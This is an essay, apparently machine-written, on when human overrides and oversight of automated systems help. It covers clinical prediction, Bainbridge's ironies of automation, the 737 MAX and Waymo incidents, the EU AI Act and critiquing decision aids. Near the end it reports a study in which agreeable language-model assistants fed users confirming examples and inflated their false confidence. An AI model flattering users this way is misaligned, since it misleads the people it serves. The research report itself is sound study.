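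Recordings alone don't show whether an adjustment was good or bad. One analysis that the NASA team cites covered more than 10 million arrivals at 32 American airports, and only 12.4% fully followed the published height and route. Some of the other crews may have been avoiding storms, and some may have been careless. To count rescues, researchers need to know why each crew deviated from procedure.

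### The broken leg

Psychologists have direct evidence on what happens when people depart from a rule, because they can compare people with a formula on the same cases. Paul Meehl gave an example of such a departure in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A sociologist's formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible person would stick with the formula. Meehl supposed that the sociologist had built and tested it on 750 cases, none of which included a broken leg. By the rule of three, that record is consistent with broken legs in up to one case in 250.

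The professor's broken leg is an unanticipated state, and here a person with one extra fact beats the formula easily. Meehl's worry was that people would see broken legs everywhere. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Take 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, of which 20 involve a broken leg or something equally decisive. The formula gets those 20 wrong and 90% of the other 980 right, for a total of 882. Now let someone override it:

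| | Formula alone | Careful override | Eager override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real exceptions spotted, out of 20 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Ordinary cases overridden | 0 | 10 | 49 |
| Correct predictions | 882 | 892 | about 861 |

The eager person spots 18 of the 20 real exceptions and wrongly sees an exception in only 5% of ordinary cases, yet does worse than the formula. Ordinary cases are so common that even this low rate of false exceptions outweighs the benefit of spotting nearly all the real ones. Novelty detectors have the same difficulty with rare inputs.

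Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies that compared the judgment of clinicians, mostly psychologists and doctors, with mechanical rules. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in a little under half of the studies and about equal in a similar number. Clinicians were clearly better in only eight. Grove and Meehl had suggested in 1996 that those few results were due partly to chance and partly to the clinicians having more information than the rule. But more information didn't always help. Clinicians did worse relative to the rules when they had interviewed the patient.

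Leli and Filskov (1984) tested what happens when clinicians can override a rule. The rule, which detected brain damage from test results, was right in 83% of new cases, while experienced clinicians working without it were right in 58%. When the clinicians could see the rule's answer, their accuracy rose to 75%, still below the 83% they would have reached by always following it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) concluded from such results that clinicians who are free to depart from a rule find too many exceptions.

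However, these averages barely reflect how well people handle rare states. A state that occurs once in 1,000 cases can change overall accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point, even if people handle it perfectly and the rule always gets it wrong. Studies of routine cases can show that people override the rule too often, but they are nearly useless for measuring how much people help in a rare disaster.

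### Forecasters, doctors and AI systems

Companies that forecast demand for their products override formulas every month. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies where a program made the first forecast and a planner could change it. In three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average, a better result than the clinical studies would suggest. Large changes helped most, and small ones often reduced accuracy. Downward changes were much more likely to help than upward ones, which more often moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

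Large adjustments probably help more than small ones because they rest on better information. A planner who cuts a forecast by half has usually learned something definite, such as the loss of a big customer. Someone who raises a forecast by 3% may be reacting to noise or to the sales department's hopes. A company could therefore save effort and gain accuracy by ignoring small changes, though planners who knew this might make bigger ones.

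Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI systems. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better. In one experiment on recognising birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%.

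A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI systems have improved a great deal since, so more tasks probably now resemble the hotel reviews. In most of the experiments, the person had little or no information that the AI lacked, so the main reason for including a person was missing.

Later results are mixed. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2025), 92 doctors decided how to manage the patients in five cases. Those who could use GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have overtaken, scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who could not. But they scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, so the trial gives no evidence that the doctors added anything to its answers.

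Zöller and colleagues (2025) used a formula to combine diagnoses of 2,133 written cases from doctors and five language models, instead of letting a doctor make the final decision. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models tended to miss different cases. People can therefore contribute something a model lacks even when they would be bad at deciding when to overrule it.

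In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published results from a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women. In one group, an AI system rated each scan and marked suspicious areas, and the rating determined whether one or two radiologists read it. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, and the radiologists had far fewer scans to read. This is strong evidence for dividing the work this way, but it doesn't show that the radiologists improved on the AI, because no group had AI alone.

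### When overriding pays

The findings are consistent with each other if overriding the machine helps only under two conditions. The person must have relevant information that the machine lacks, and must be able to tell when that information should change the decision. The planner who knew that a customer had left met both conditions, as did the Qantas crew, who had seen the leak and knew what it could mean for moving fuel. Leli and Filskov's clinicians did not meet the first condition, because they had the same test results as the rule.

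In a radiology experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), the AI had only the X-ray, while some radiologists also had the patient's history. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists did not combine the predictions well with what they already knew. They gave the AI too little weight and treated its reading and their own as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray.

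How sure a person has to be depends on the stakes. Let *G* be the average gain from a justified override, *L* the average loss from an unjustified one, and *q* the share of overrides that are justified. Overriding pays on the whole when

*q* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

In the broken-leg example, a justified override turns a certain error into a correct prediction, so *G* is 1. An unjustified one lowers the chance of being right from 90% to 10%, so *L* is 0.8. At least 44% of overrides must therefore be justified to avoid lowering accuracy overall, and only 27% of the eager person's were. For the fire officer, suppose a needless retreat does 1 unit of harm and a floor collapse with the crew inside does 100. He should then leave even if only one such alarm in 50 is real. Being quick to see exceptions is useful for the officer because a needless retreat does so little harm by comparison, but it is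 a fault in a clinician who predicts ordinary cases.

In 2009, Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgment, tried to settle their disagreement about expert intuition. They agreed that it deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice with good feedback. The second condition is hard to meet in the unanticipated states that people are supposed to handle, because nobody has practised them. An expert who knows the usual fires well can still tell when a fire isn't behaving like them. But he can't tell from experience what the new state is or which action suits it, and his confidence may be no guide to whether he is right.

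The first condition can also stop holding. A camera had the leak on the Qantas aircraft in view, and engineers could connect such a camera to a program that checks for leaks. Overrides help them decide what to connect. Brézillon describes a method from 1988 in which an expert supplies a new rule only when an existing one fails. The new rule is stored with the failed one to preserve the circumstances. If operators record a reason for each override, designers get the same kind of material, and they can also work out *q* once they know the outcomes.

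## What happens when the machine hands over to a person

The fire officers and the United crew were already in charge when their situations became unfamiliar. A person who backs up a machine has usually been watching it work, perhaps for months, and takes control only when something happens that the machine can't handle. This is a handover, in which control or a decision passes from machine to person while the situation is still unfolding. How well people cope with a handover depends a good deal on what they were doing before it.

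### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants that run continuously, such as chemical works. She began with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates everything he can specify. The operator is left with the tasks "which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks may have nothing else in common, and the designer may have given little thought to helping anyone do them. In practice, the operator has to watch the machine and take over if it goes wrong.

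Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner, and he then has trouble telling whether a swing comes from the fault or from his own correction. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and people acquire it only by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned on manual ones, and that later generations would lack that experience.

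The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Operators of manual plants came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. By the time they took over, they had worked out what was likely to happen next and what they might do about it. An operator who has to act within a minute of an alarm has only the current readings to go on.

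Finally, a handover comes when something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual and less other work. Suppose a plant has 50 upsets a year and the operators handle them all by hand. If a machine then takes over the 49 easiest, the operators have only the hardest one each year to practise on.

Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-80 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats wrongly set. The warning system that should have alerted the crew did not work, and all but one of the people aboard died. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers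 without noticing what they are.

Even an attentive operator may be unable to check the machine's decisions. If the designers installed a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, the operator can't repeat its reasoning in time. He can only decide whether the result looks acceptable, using the judgment that the designers considered inadequate.

Bainbridge's argument is strongest against designers' estimates of how often the machine and the operator will both fail. It does not show that automation makes accidents more likely overall. Suppose a machine mishandles one upset in 1,000 and a practised operator mishandles one in 100. A designer who treats these failures as independent will expect both to fail once in 100,000 upsets. But an operator who has been watching for months might mishandle one in five of the hard cases that the machine gets wrong. Both would then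 fail once in 5,000 upsets, which is 20 times as often as the designer expected but still only a fifth as often as the machine alone.

Bainbridge suggested that the machine should shut down the plant automatically where this is simple and cheap. Elsewhere, operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise in a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, but instructors can teach general strategies using rare faults that trainees haven't seen. She pointed out that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least practice.

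She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", since a controller that keeps correcting for a fault can hide it. In 1985 one engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated until it no longer could, and the aircraft fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it.

### Out of the loop

Researchers describe people in this position as "out of the loop". In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the effect of this using a navigation task and an expert system that could help with it. A review of aviation automation by MITRE, an American research organisation, summarises the five levels of automation they compared. At the lowest level, people worked alone. At the second, the system made suggestions. At the third, it decided and acted if the person agreed. At the fourth, it acted unless the person vetoed it, and at the highest level, people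 did nothing.

When the expert system failed and the participants had to decide for themselves, those who had understood the situation less well under automation took longer. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the poorer understanding was that people had gone from working with the information to passively receiving it. If so, a better display would help only partly, because people take in less of the same information when they have no reason to use it.

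In a follow-up experiment, *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), Kaber and Endsley tested which parts of a job people should keep. They divided control into monitoring, thinking of options, choosing one and carrying it out, and assigned these to the person, the computer or both in ten different ways. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. They dealt with the most boxes when they planned the work and the computer helped to carry it out, and with fewer when the computer also proposed strategies. Bainbridge reports a similar result from a 1980 study, in which people made the decisions anyway, so checking the computer only added to their work. But Kaber and Endsley's experiment doesn't support doing everything by hand, because the students let the most boxes reach the centre when they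 had no help.

### The lumberjack dispute

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared different degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how closely that order matched the order of the results. A score of 1 means performance improved at every step up in automation, and −1 means it got worse at every step.

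| | Experiments with data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

They called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm seemed greatest when automation moved from helping people interpret information to choosing actions for them. In experiments that crossed that boundary, the score for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six appear to have measured it, so the figure is much less reliable than it looks.

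These scores show the direction of an effect but not its size, so they aren't enough to decide whether a plant should automate less. Suppose more automation cuts routine errors from 5 to 2 in every 1,000 decisions, and the automation breaks down once in those 1,000. If the chance of a human error after a breakdown rises from 10% to 50%, the company avoids about 3 routine errors but adds an average of 0.4 errors after breakdowns. More automation is then worthwhile unless an error after a breakdown does more than 7.5 times as much harm as a routine one, which may well be true in a plant that can explode.

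Most of the experiments used students and simple tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect with licensed nuclear crews in a full plant simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and the researchers found no effect on workload or on performance when something failed. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so one cannot deduce from results with simple tasks how people will perform in a control room.

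Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) that the experiment had not tested their claim. They pointed out that a valve in the plant failed, but the automation, a computer system that helped crews follow procedures, never did. More help could easily improve crews' response to a plant fault, but this doesn't show how they would cope if the help disappeared or was wrong. The experiment also had only eight crews in each condition and no measure of routine performance. Its measure of awareness tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, and they could know that without knowing whether a particular valve was open. When researchers asked them directly, operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.

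The reply seems right about what the experiment tested. But the objection still matters, because the original 18 experiments are weak evidence about control rooms, and a failing valve with working automation is a common kind of emergency. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues studied railway signalling, another complex control task, and found that perceived workload fell as automation increased, even during disruption. The two sides have since argued about what should count as an automation failure. In 2024, Skraaning and Jamieson examined several airline accidents to show that such failures are much more complicated than a system simply stopping.

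A machine that has misdiagnosed its state usually keeps running, so the person has to notice the mistake and counteract the machine while it is still acting. In some ways this is harder than taking over from a machine that has stopped.

### Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and at steep angles to the oncoming air they tended to push the plane's nose up further. Boeing added a program called MCAS, which adjusted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The original version acted when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and an angle sensor read above a threshold. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a high reading from one was enough. The program had no way to detect that the sensor was wrong and the nose was not too high.

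According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing had assessed the hazard of the program activating by mistake and classed it as "major", less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". That rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, act at once to relieve the force on the controls, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric motor that adjusts the tail. Guidance from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions.

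Boeing also tested pilots' responses in a simulator. The engineers moved the simulated tail as the program would have moved it, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and saw the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor that could set the program off. In the real aircraft, the sensor's false readings also made the control column shake, which warns of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit did not match. The airline crews, unlike the test pilots, therefore had to diagnose several problems at once, some of which pointed to other procedures.

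The fault occurred on three flights. On the first, in October 2018, a Lion Air crew used their trim switches to oppose the program several times before they realised that the aircraft was adjusting its own tail. The captain switched the motor off and on again, and the problem returned almost immediately. This was good evidence for his diagnosis, so he turned the motor off for the rest of the flight. Like United's crew, they also had the advantage of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit.

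The next day, another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta. The program pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew opposed it each time but never turned off the motor. They did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, but the tail was still out of position, so they had to keep pulling hard on the controls. The recorded data suggest that they later turned the motor back on, perhaps to help move the tail. The program pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died.

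The Ethiopian crew came close to the right diagnosis, but the safety analysis had also assumed that pilots would act quickly enough to keep the forces manageable. The NTSB compared both crews' difficulties with those of the crew on Air France 447. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany a fault, and that the FAA develop methods for validating assumptions about how pilots respond.

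A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a faulty activation in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic. The usual assumption was a four-second response. When the FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, it required simulator training and a redesigned program that compares both sensors, acts only once for each high-angle event, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. Most of these changes make the design less dependent on the crew diagnosing a fault quickly.

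### Eight hundred cars with the same question

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis were programmed to treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, but a car could also send a remote worker a request to confirm its choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion. The company suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

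Some invented figures show how quickly this can happen. The average number of remote workers busy at any moment is

cars × requests per car per hour × hours per answer

If 800 cars each make one request every two hours and each answer takes 30 seconds (1/120 of an hour), answering them keeps about 3.3 people busy (800 × 0.5 × 1/120). If each car makes twelve requests an hour, it keeps 80 people busy (800 × 12 × 1/120).

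Ten people on duty would seem to be enough for ordinary days. If requests arrive independently, more than ten cars would need an answer at once less than 0.1% of the time. On the day of the power cut, those ten people could answer 20 requests a minute, but 160 arrived in the first minute. The queue would eventually stop growing, because a waiting car makes no new requests. If each car drives for five minutes between an answer and its next request, only about 100 cars would be moving at any time, and the other 700 would each be waiting about 35 minutes for an answer.

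The figure of 0.1% is wrong for that day because it depends on the requests being independent. A power cut causes hundreds of cars to send requests at the same time, just as one flood can disable two pumps. Unusual states often affect many machines at once, so a company can't use the average rate of requests to work out how many people it needs.

Each car's request may still look sensible by itself. Under a deferral rule that compares the disruption from asking with the harm from a mistake, a car will ask when an answer takes 30 seconds. Asking causes far more disruption when the answer takes half an hour and the car is blocking a junction, so the rule needs the current waiting time as an input.

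Before Waymo published its account, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* (2025) that the company might have handled its queue badly as well as having too few people. Some taxis were blocking others, so the order in which workers answered requests may have mattered. He also pointed out that a power cut can disable wireless communications, and then no number of remote workers would help. Smith argues that if a car simply stops in a traffic lane while it waits, its maker should arguably not describe it as able to manage without a human driver.

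Waymo wrote that it had adopted the confirmation requests out of caution when it had fewer cars. It said it would now give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The remote workers had been overloaded, and the company responded partly by relying on their checks less. That is reasonable if the cars' choices were nearly always right, but Waymo did not publish how often the workers had disagreed with those choices or how many cars had stalled.

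California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the service, said within days that it was looking into the stoppages. Since July 2026, a state law passed two years earlier has also let emergency officials tell a company to keep its driverless cars out of an area. The company must pass that instruction to its fleet within two minutes.

### A legal duty to oversee

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Systems that the Act classes as high-risk include programs that sort job applications or assess whether someone can repay a loan. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be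 able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the system too much.

How much oversight the Act requires depends on the risk, the context and how independently the system works. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remotely identifying people by their faces or other physical features, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under a separate article, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

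These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first is for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and the second is for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as lifts. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to aircraft or cars, which have their own approval rules.

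The legal scholar Ben Green criticised this kind of duty in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies from various countries and found that most assumed people could do things the evidence suggests they usually can't, such as recognising which of a program's recommendations are wrong. Green argued that such policies fail to help and also do harm, because they make a faulty program seem acceptable and shift the blame for its mistakes to the person supervising it. The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits his concern about blame. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator in the car pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

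One reply is that people are in the loop for several reasons besides correcting errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, include explaining the decision to the person it affects and treating that person with dignity. They want lawmakers to specify which role the human has and to provide what that role requires. A clerk who can't improve a loan program's accuracy may still be able to hear an applicant's objection. This is a good reason to keep the clerk, but it doesn't help if the regulator is counting on him to catch the program's mistakes.

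Sterz and colleagues (2024) accept that oversight often fails. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they argue that for it to work, overseers need enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, control over their own conduct, and suitable intentions. Article 14 and its companion on competence and training provide for some of this, so they go further than only requiring a person to take the final decision. However, an overseer who has 20 seconds for each case and the same data as the program can make little use of a right to reverse its decisions.

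Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt a program, that it suits the task and that there is evidence people can oversee it as planned; he does not propose simply removing people. The NTSB similarly recommended validating assumptions about pilots. Article 14 requires designs that enable effective oversight but doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

An organisation could measure that share by adding known errors to the program's output. By the rule of three, if overseers caught 60 errors out of 60, the organisation could be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of errors of that kind. But Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators distrust it. Overseers who knew about the test might also be more alert than usual, and the result would cover only the kinds of error that somebody had thought to add.

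## Decision support that proposes answers and support that questions them

A program that advises a person draws on the same stored knowledge as a program that acts by itself. If the advising program's designers did not foresee the present state, it has no right answer for that state but may still display a wrong one. The person making the final decision then has to reject a plausible answer, often without an alternative.

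Some of the program's knowledge may still be valid when its stored answer is not. This may include current readings, a way to calculate what an action would cost, rules that any acceptable answer must meet, and a record of what other people did in similar situations. A person can use these even if the program has not recognised the state. The design problem is how to offer them without steering the person towards a wrong answer.

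### The machine consultant

Woods described a typical computer consultant of the 1980s. The user starts a session, the program asks for data and offers a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it. Its designers concentrate on making the solutions usually correct. They have not automated collecting data or carrying out decisions, so they use the person as an interface between the machine and its surroundings.

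The program therefore determines what data the person gathers. According to Woods, some designers of medical programs proposed letting doctors enter facts they considered important, even if the program would not use them, so that the doctors would accept its answers more readily. This is a poor arrangement for an unanticipated state, because the decisive fact may well be one that the program never requests.

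The person also has to filter out bad solutions. The system often outputs a list of diagnoses with a confidence number for each, like the weights of 0.3 and 0.2 in MYCIN's rule. These numbers usually give only a ranking, so a diagnosis with 0.6 is more likely than one with 0.3 but not necessarily twice as likely. A doctor who reads them as probabilities and weighs them against the harm of each possible mistake can easily make the wrong decision.

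Woods's sharpest criticism is that the user is responsible for the outcome but has little practical authority over it. Suppose either a doctor or the program is right, and she is 70% sure that she is. Her employer will blame her four times as heavily for wrongly overriding the program as for wrongly following it. Her expected blame is 0.3 × 4, or 1.2, if she overrides it and 0.7 if she follows it. She therefore follows the program, although she thinks it is probably wrong, and would override it only if she were more than 80% sure. Woods notes that people who refer a problem to a human specialist generally hand over both responsibility and authority.

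Woods found a better model in studies of people advising other people. Alty and Coombs had observed university computer users consulting specialists. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for particular facts and then announced a solution, which often dealt with the immediate trouble but not with what the user was trying to do. In the better sessions, the two worked out together what the problem was. Woods concluded that a good adviser must be able to answer questions such as what an action would do, what side effects it would have and what it depends on.

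Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who used an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The technicians varied in experience, and the faults varied in difficulty. The researchers compared each session with an ideal path from the symptoms to the fault. Sessions left that path when an instruction was unclear, when someone had to recover from a mistake, or when the situation was outside the program's competence. Technicians who passively followed the program's instructions spent more time on unproductive lines of investigation and reached more dead ends than those who formed their own ideas about the fault and steered the session. But the technicians chose how to work, so better technicians may have been more active, which would explain part of the difference.

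### Pilots and an early suggestion

An experiment that assigns people to different versions of a program avoids that difficulty. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to change the routes of flights already in the air. They randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions:

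| | Pilot sketches routes, program calculates fuel and time | Pilot sets limits, program finds the shortest route within them | Program suggests a route unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | Yes | No | No |
| Sketching and limits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Automatic | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The limits covered turbulence, rain and the destination. The researchers told pilots with the automatic version that they could accept the suggested route, keep the original one or develop their own.

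In one of the four cases, the program recommended a poor route because it treated weather forecasts as certain. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder describe its poor routes as the best for fuel but riskier than people would accept. Suppose a route close to a storm needs no extra fuel if the forecast is right, but requires a detour that burns an extra 3,000 kg if the storm drifts. A wider route uses 400 kg extra either way. The wider route uses less fuel on average if the chance of drift is above 400/3,000, or about 13%, and it is also safer. A program that treats this chance as zero will always choose the route close to the storm.

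Smith, McCoy and colleagues report in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that one of the designs led four times as many pilots to accept a poor route. If this compares two groups of ten, the counts were either four and one or eight and two. Four and one would be weak evidence, because if five of the 20 pilots were going to accept the poor route whichever design they used, at least four of the five would be in the group using that design by chance about 15% of the time.

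The researchers also ran the experiment with airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, drew on the results from 27 dispatchers and the 30 pilots. They found that a suggestion that appears early in people's own thinking can change how they assess the situation and compare the alternatives. They describe keeping a person in the loop as designers' usual "safety valve" for brittleness, a sharp fall in a system's performance just outside its validity range. This safeguard is less effective if the program has already influenced the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes.

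Missing information does not explain this effect. Pilots using the automatic version had every map, forecast and tool that the other two versions offered, and could have used them to reject its suggestion. Hayes and colleagues report that the effect seemed weaker when people explored the problem before seeing the program's solution.

### Letting the person answer first

A critiquing system requires the person to propose a plan or a diagnosis first, and the program then comments on it. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, explains that such programs can work with limited knowledge and therefore suit open-ended problems where nobody could give a program all the knowledge it would need.

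A simplified example from a blood bank shows how a program can criticise an answer when it can't supply the right one. Before a transfusion, a technologist checks whether the patient's blood contains antibodies that would attack the donor's red cells. She mixes it with test cells whose antigens, the markers that antibodies attach to, are known:

| Test cells | Antigen K | Antigen E | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
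| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |

If she answers that the patient has an antibody to K, the program can show that cell 2 carries K but did not react, and that cell 3 lacks K but did. An antibody to E explains all three results. Suppose she then tests a fourth cell that has neither antigen, and it reacts too. A program that covers only K and E can't identify the antibody responsible, but it can still show that an antibody to E does not explain the fourth reaction. The same kind of contradiction revealed the stray connection in Davis's circuit.

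Some critiquing programs work out their own answer and comment on any difference from the user's. In an unanticipated state, such a program may object to a correct answer because it cannot reach that answer itself. The user still has to filter the program's output, but at least she has her own reasons to weigh against it.

In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared a group of medical technologists who used a critic for this task with a group who had no decision support. Over four cases, the group with the critic made significantly fewer misdiagnoses. If the critic had made no difference, the chance of so large a gap would have been less than five in a million. In the case beyond the program's knowledge, however, the group with the critic showed only a trend towards better performance.

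A trend in one case can't establish that critiquing helps in unanticipated states, but it shows no sign of the harm that an early suggestion caused in flight planning. The two experiments are only loosely comparable, because their tasks differed and Guerlain and colleagues compared their critic with no help, not with a program that proposed answers.

Critiquing also takes more of the user's time, and early proposals may do better in ordinary cases. Suppose a program meets 1,000 planning problems, ten of which are unforeseen and outside its knowledge. With early proposals, planners choose a bad plan in 1% of the ordinary cases and 40% of the unforeseen ones, or about 14 bad plans in total. With critiquing, the rates are 2% and 10%, or about 21 bad plans. On these invented figures, critiquing is better only if a bad plan in an unforeseen case does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as one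 in an ordinary case.

Designers can try to make a program less assertive in either arrangement. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) gives 14 rules for joint work between people and machines, including one to use the least assertive technology that will do the job. Jalaeian and colleagues revised the rules after 21 practitioners tried them on existing designs. That process shows whether designers can apply the rules, but not whether the resulting designs help people make better decisions.

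### One suggestion or several

In a British trial with family doctors, early help improved diagnosis more than late help, although the results so far suggest that a program should wait until the person has an answer. Kostopoulou and colleagues (2015) asked 297 doctors to diagnose simulated patients. Some saw a list of possible diagnoses before they began asking questions, some saw one only after they had reached a diagnosis, and the rest saw none. Doctors without a list were right 63% of the time, those with an early list 69%, and those with a late list 64%.

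The likely reason is that the doctors saw a list and the flight planners saw one route. A single suggestion gives people something to confirm, while a list may remind them of possibilities to rule out. According to Hayes and colleagues, the flight-planning researchers had suspected that showing several solutions at once would reduce the harm, but they did not test this. A list can also mislead if the true state isn't on it, as the pruned fault trees did. The trial did not test for this danger.

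Language-model assistants raise the question again because they can propose one answer, list several or criticise the user's. In a trial with 70 clinicians, Everett and colleagues (2025) varied whether the clinician or the model gave an opinion on a case first. The model then summarised where the two agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the model went first, 82% when they went first, and 75% with conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant.

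This does not show that order is unimportant in an unanticipated state. The model scored 90% alone, so the cases were largely within its competence and its early opinions were usually good. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of wrong advice on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI. All had access to a model's recommendations on six written cases, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, against about 85% for the others. Their training evidently did not make them reliable at rejecting bad advice, though planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than a model's own.

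An assistant can also narrow people's thinking by agreeing with them. Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied this with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's puzzle. In the original, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a hidden rule and try to work it out. Many guess "numbers that go up by two", test only examples that fit their guess, and never discover that the rule allows any increasing numbers.

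Suppose someone thinks the narrow rule and the wide one equally likely, and the next example is 10, 12, 14. If the example came at random from all the sequences that obey the true rule, it was certain to go up by two under the narrow rule but had perhaps one chance in 50 of doing so under the wide one. The odds then become 50 to 1 in favour of the narrow rule. If an assistant chose the example because it fitted the person's guess, it would have gone up by two under either rule, and the odds should stay even. Someone who doesn't realise how the assistant chose will become confident in the narrow rule, even though the example gave no evidence for it.

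Batista and Griffiths found this pattern among 557 participants. An ordinary language model hindered discovery of the rule and raised confidence about as much as one instructed to be agreeable. About five times as many people found the rule when they received random examples instead. A critic that mainly looks for evidence supporting the user's diagnosis would therefore defeat its purpose, and in a control room it could strengthen the kind of fixation that Woods described.

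Assistants may also make different people think alike. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed experiments in which people brainstormed with and without ChatGPT, and found that the pool of ideas from those who used it was usually less varied. Brainstorming about toys and gifts is very different from diagnosing a fault, but a team that asks several members for independent opinions gets less from them if they have all consulted the same model.

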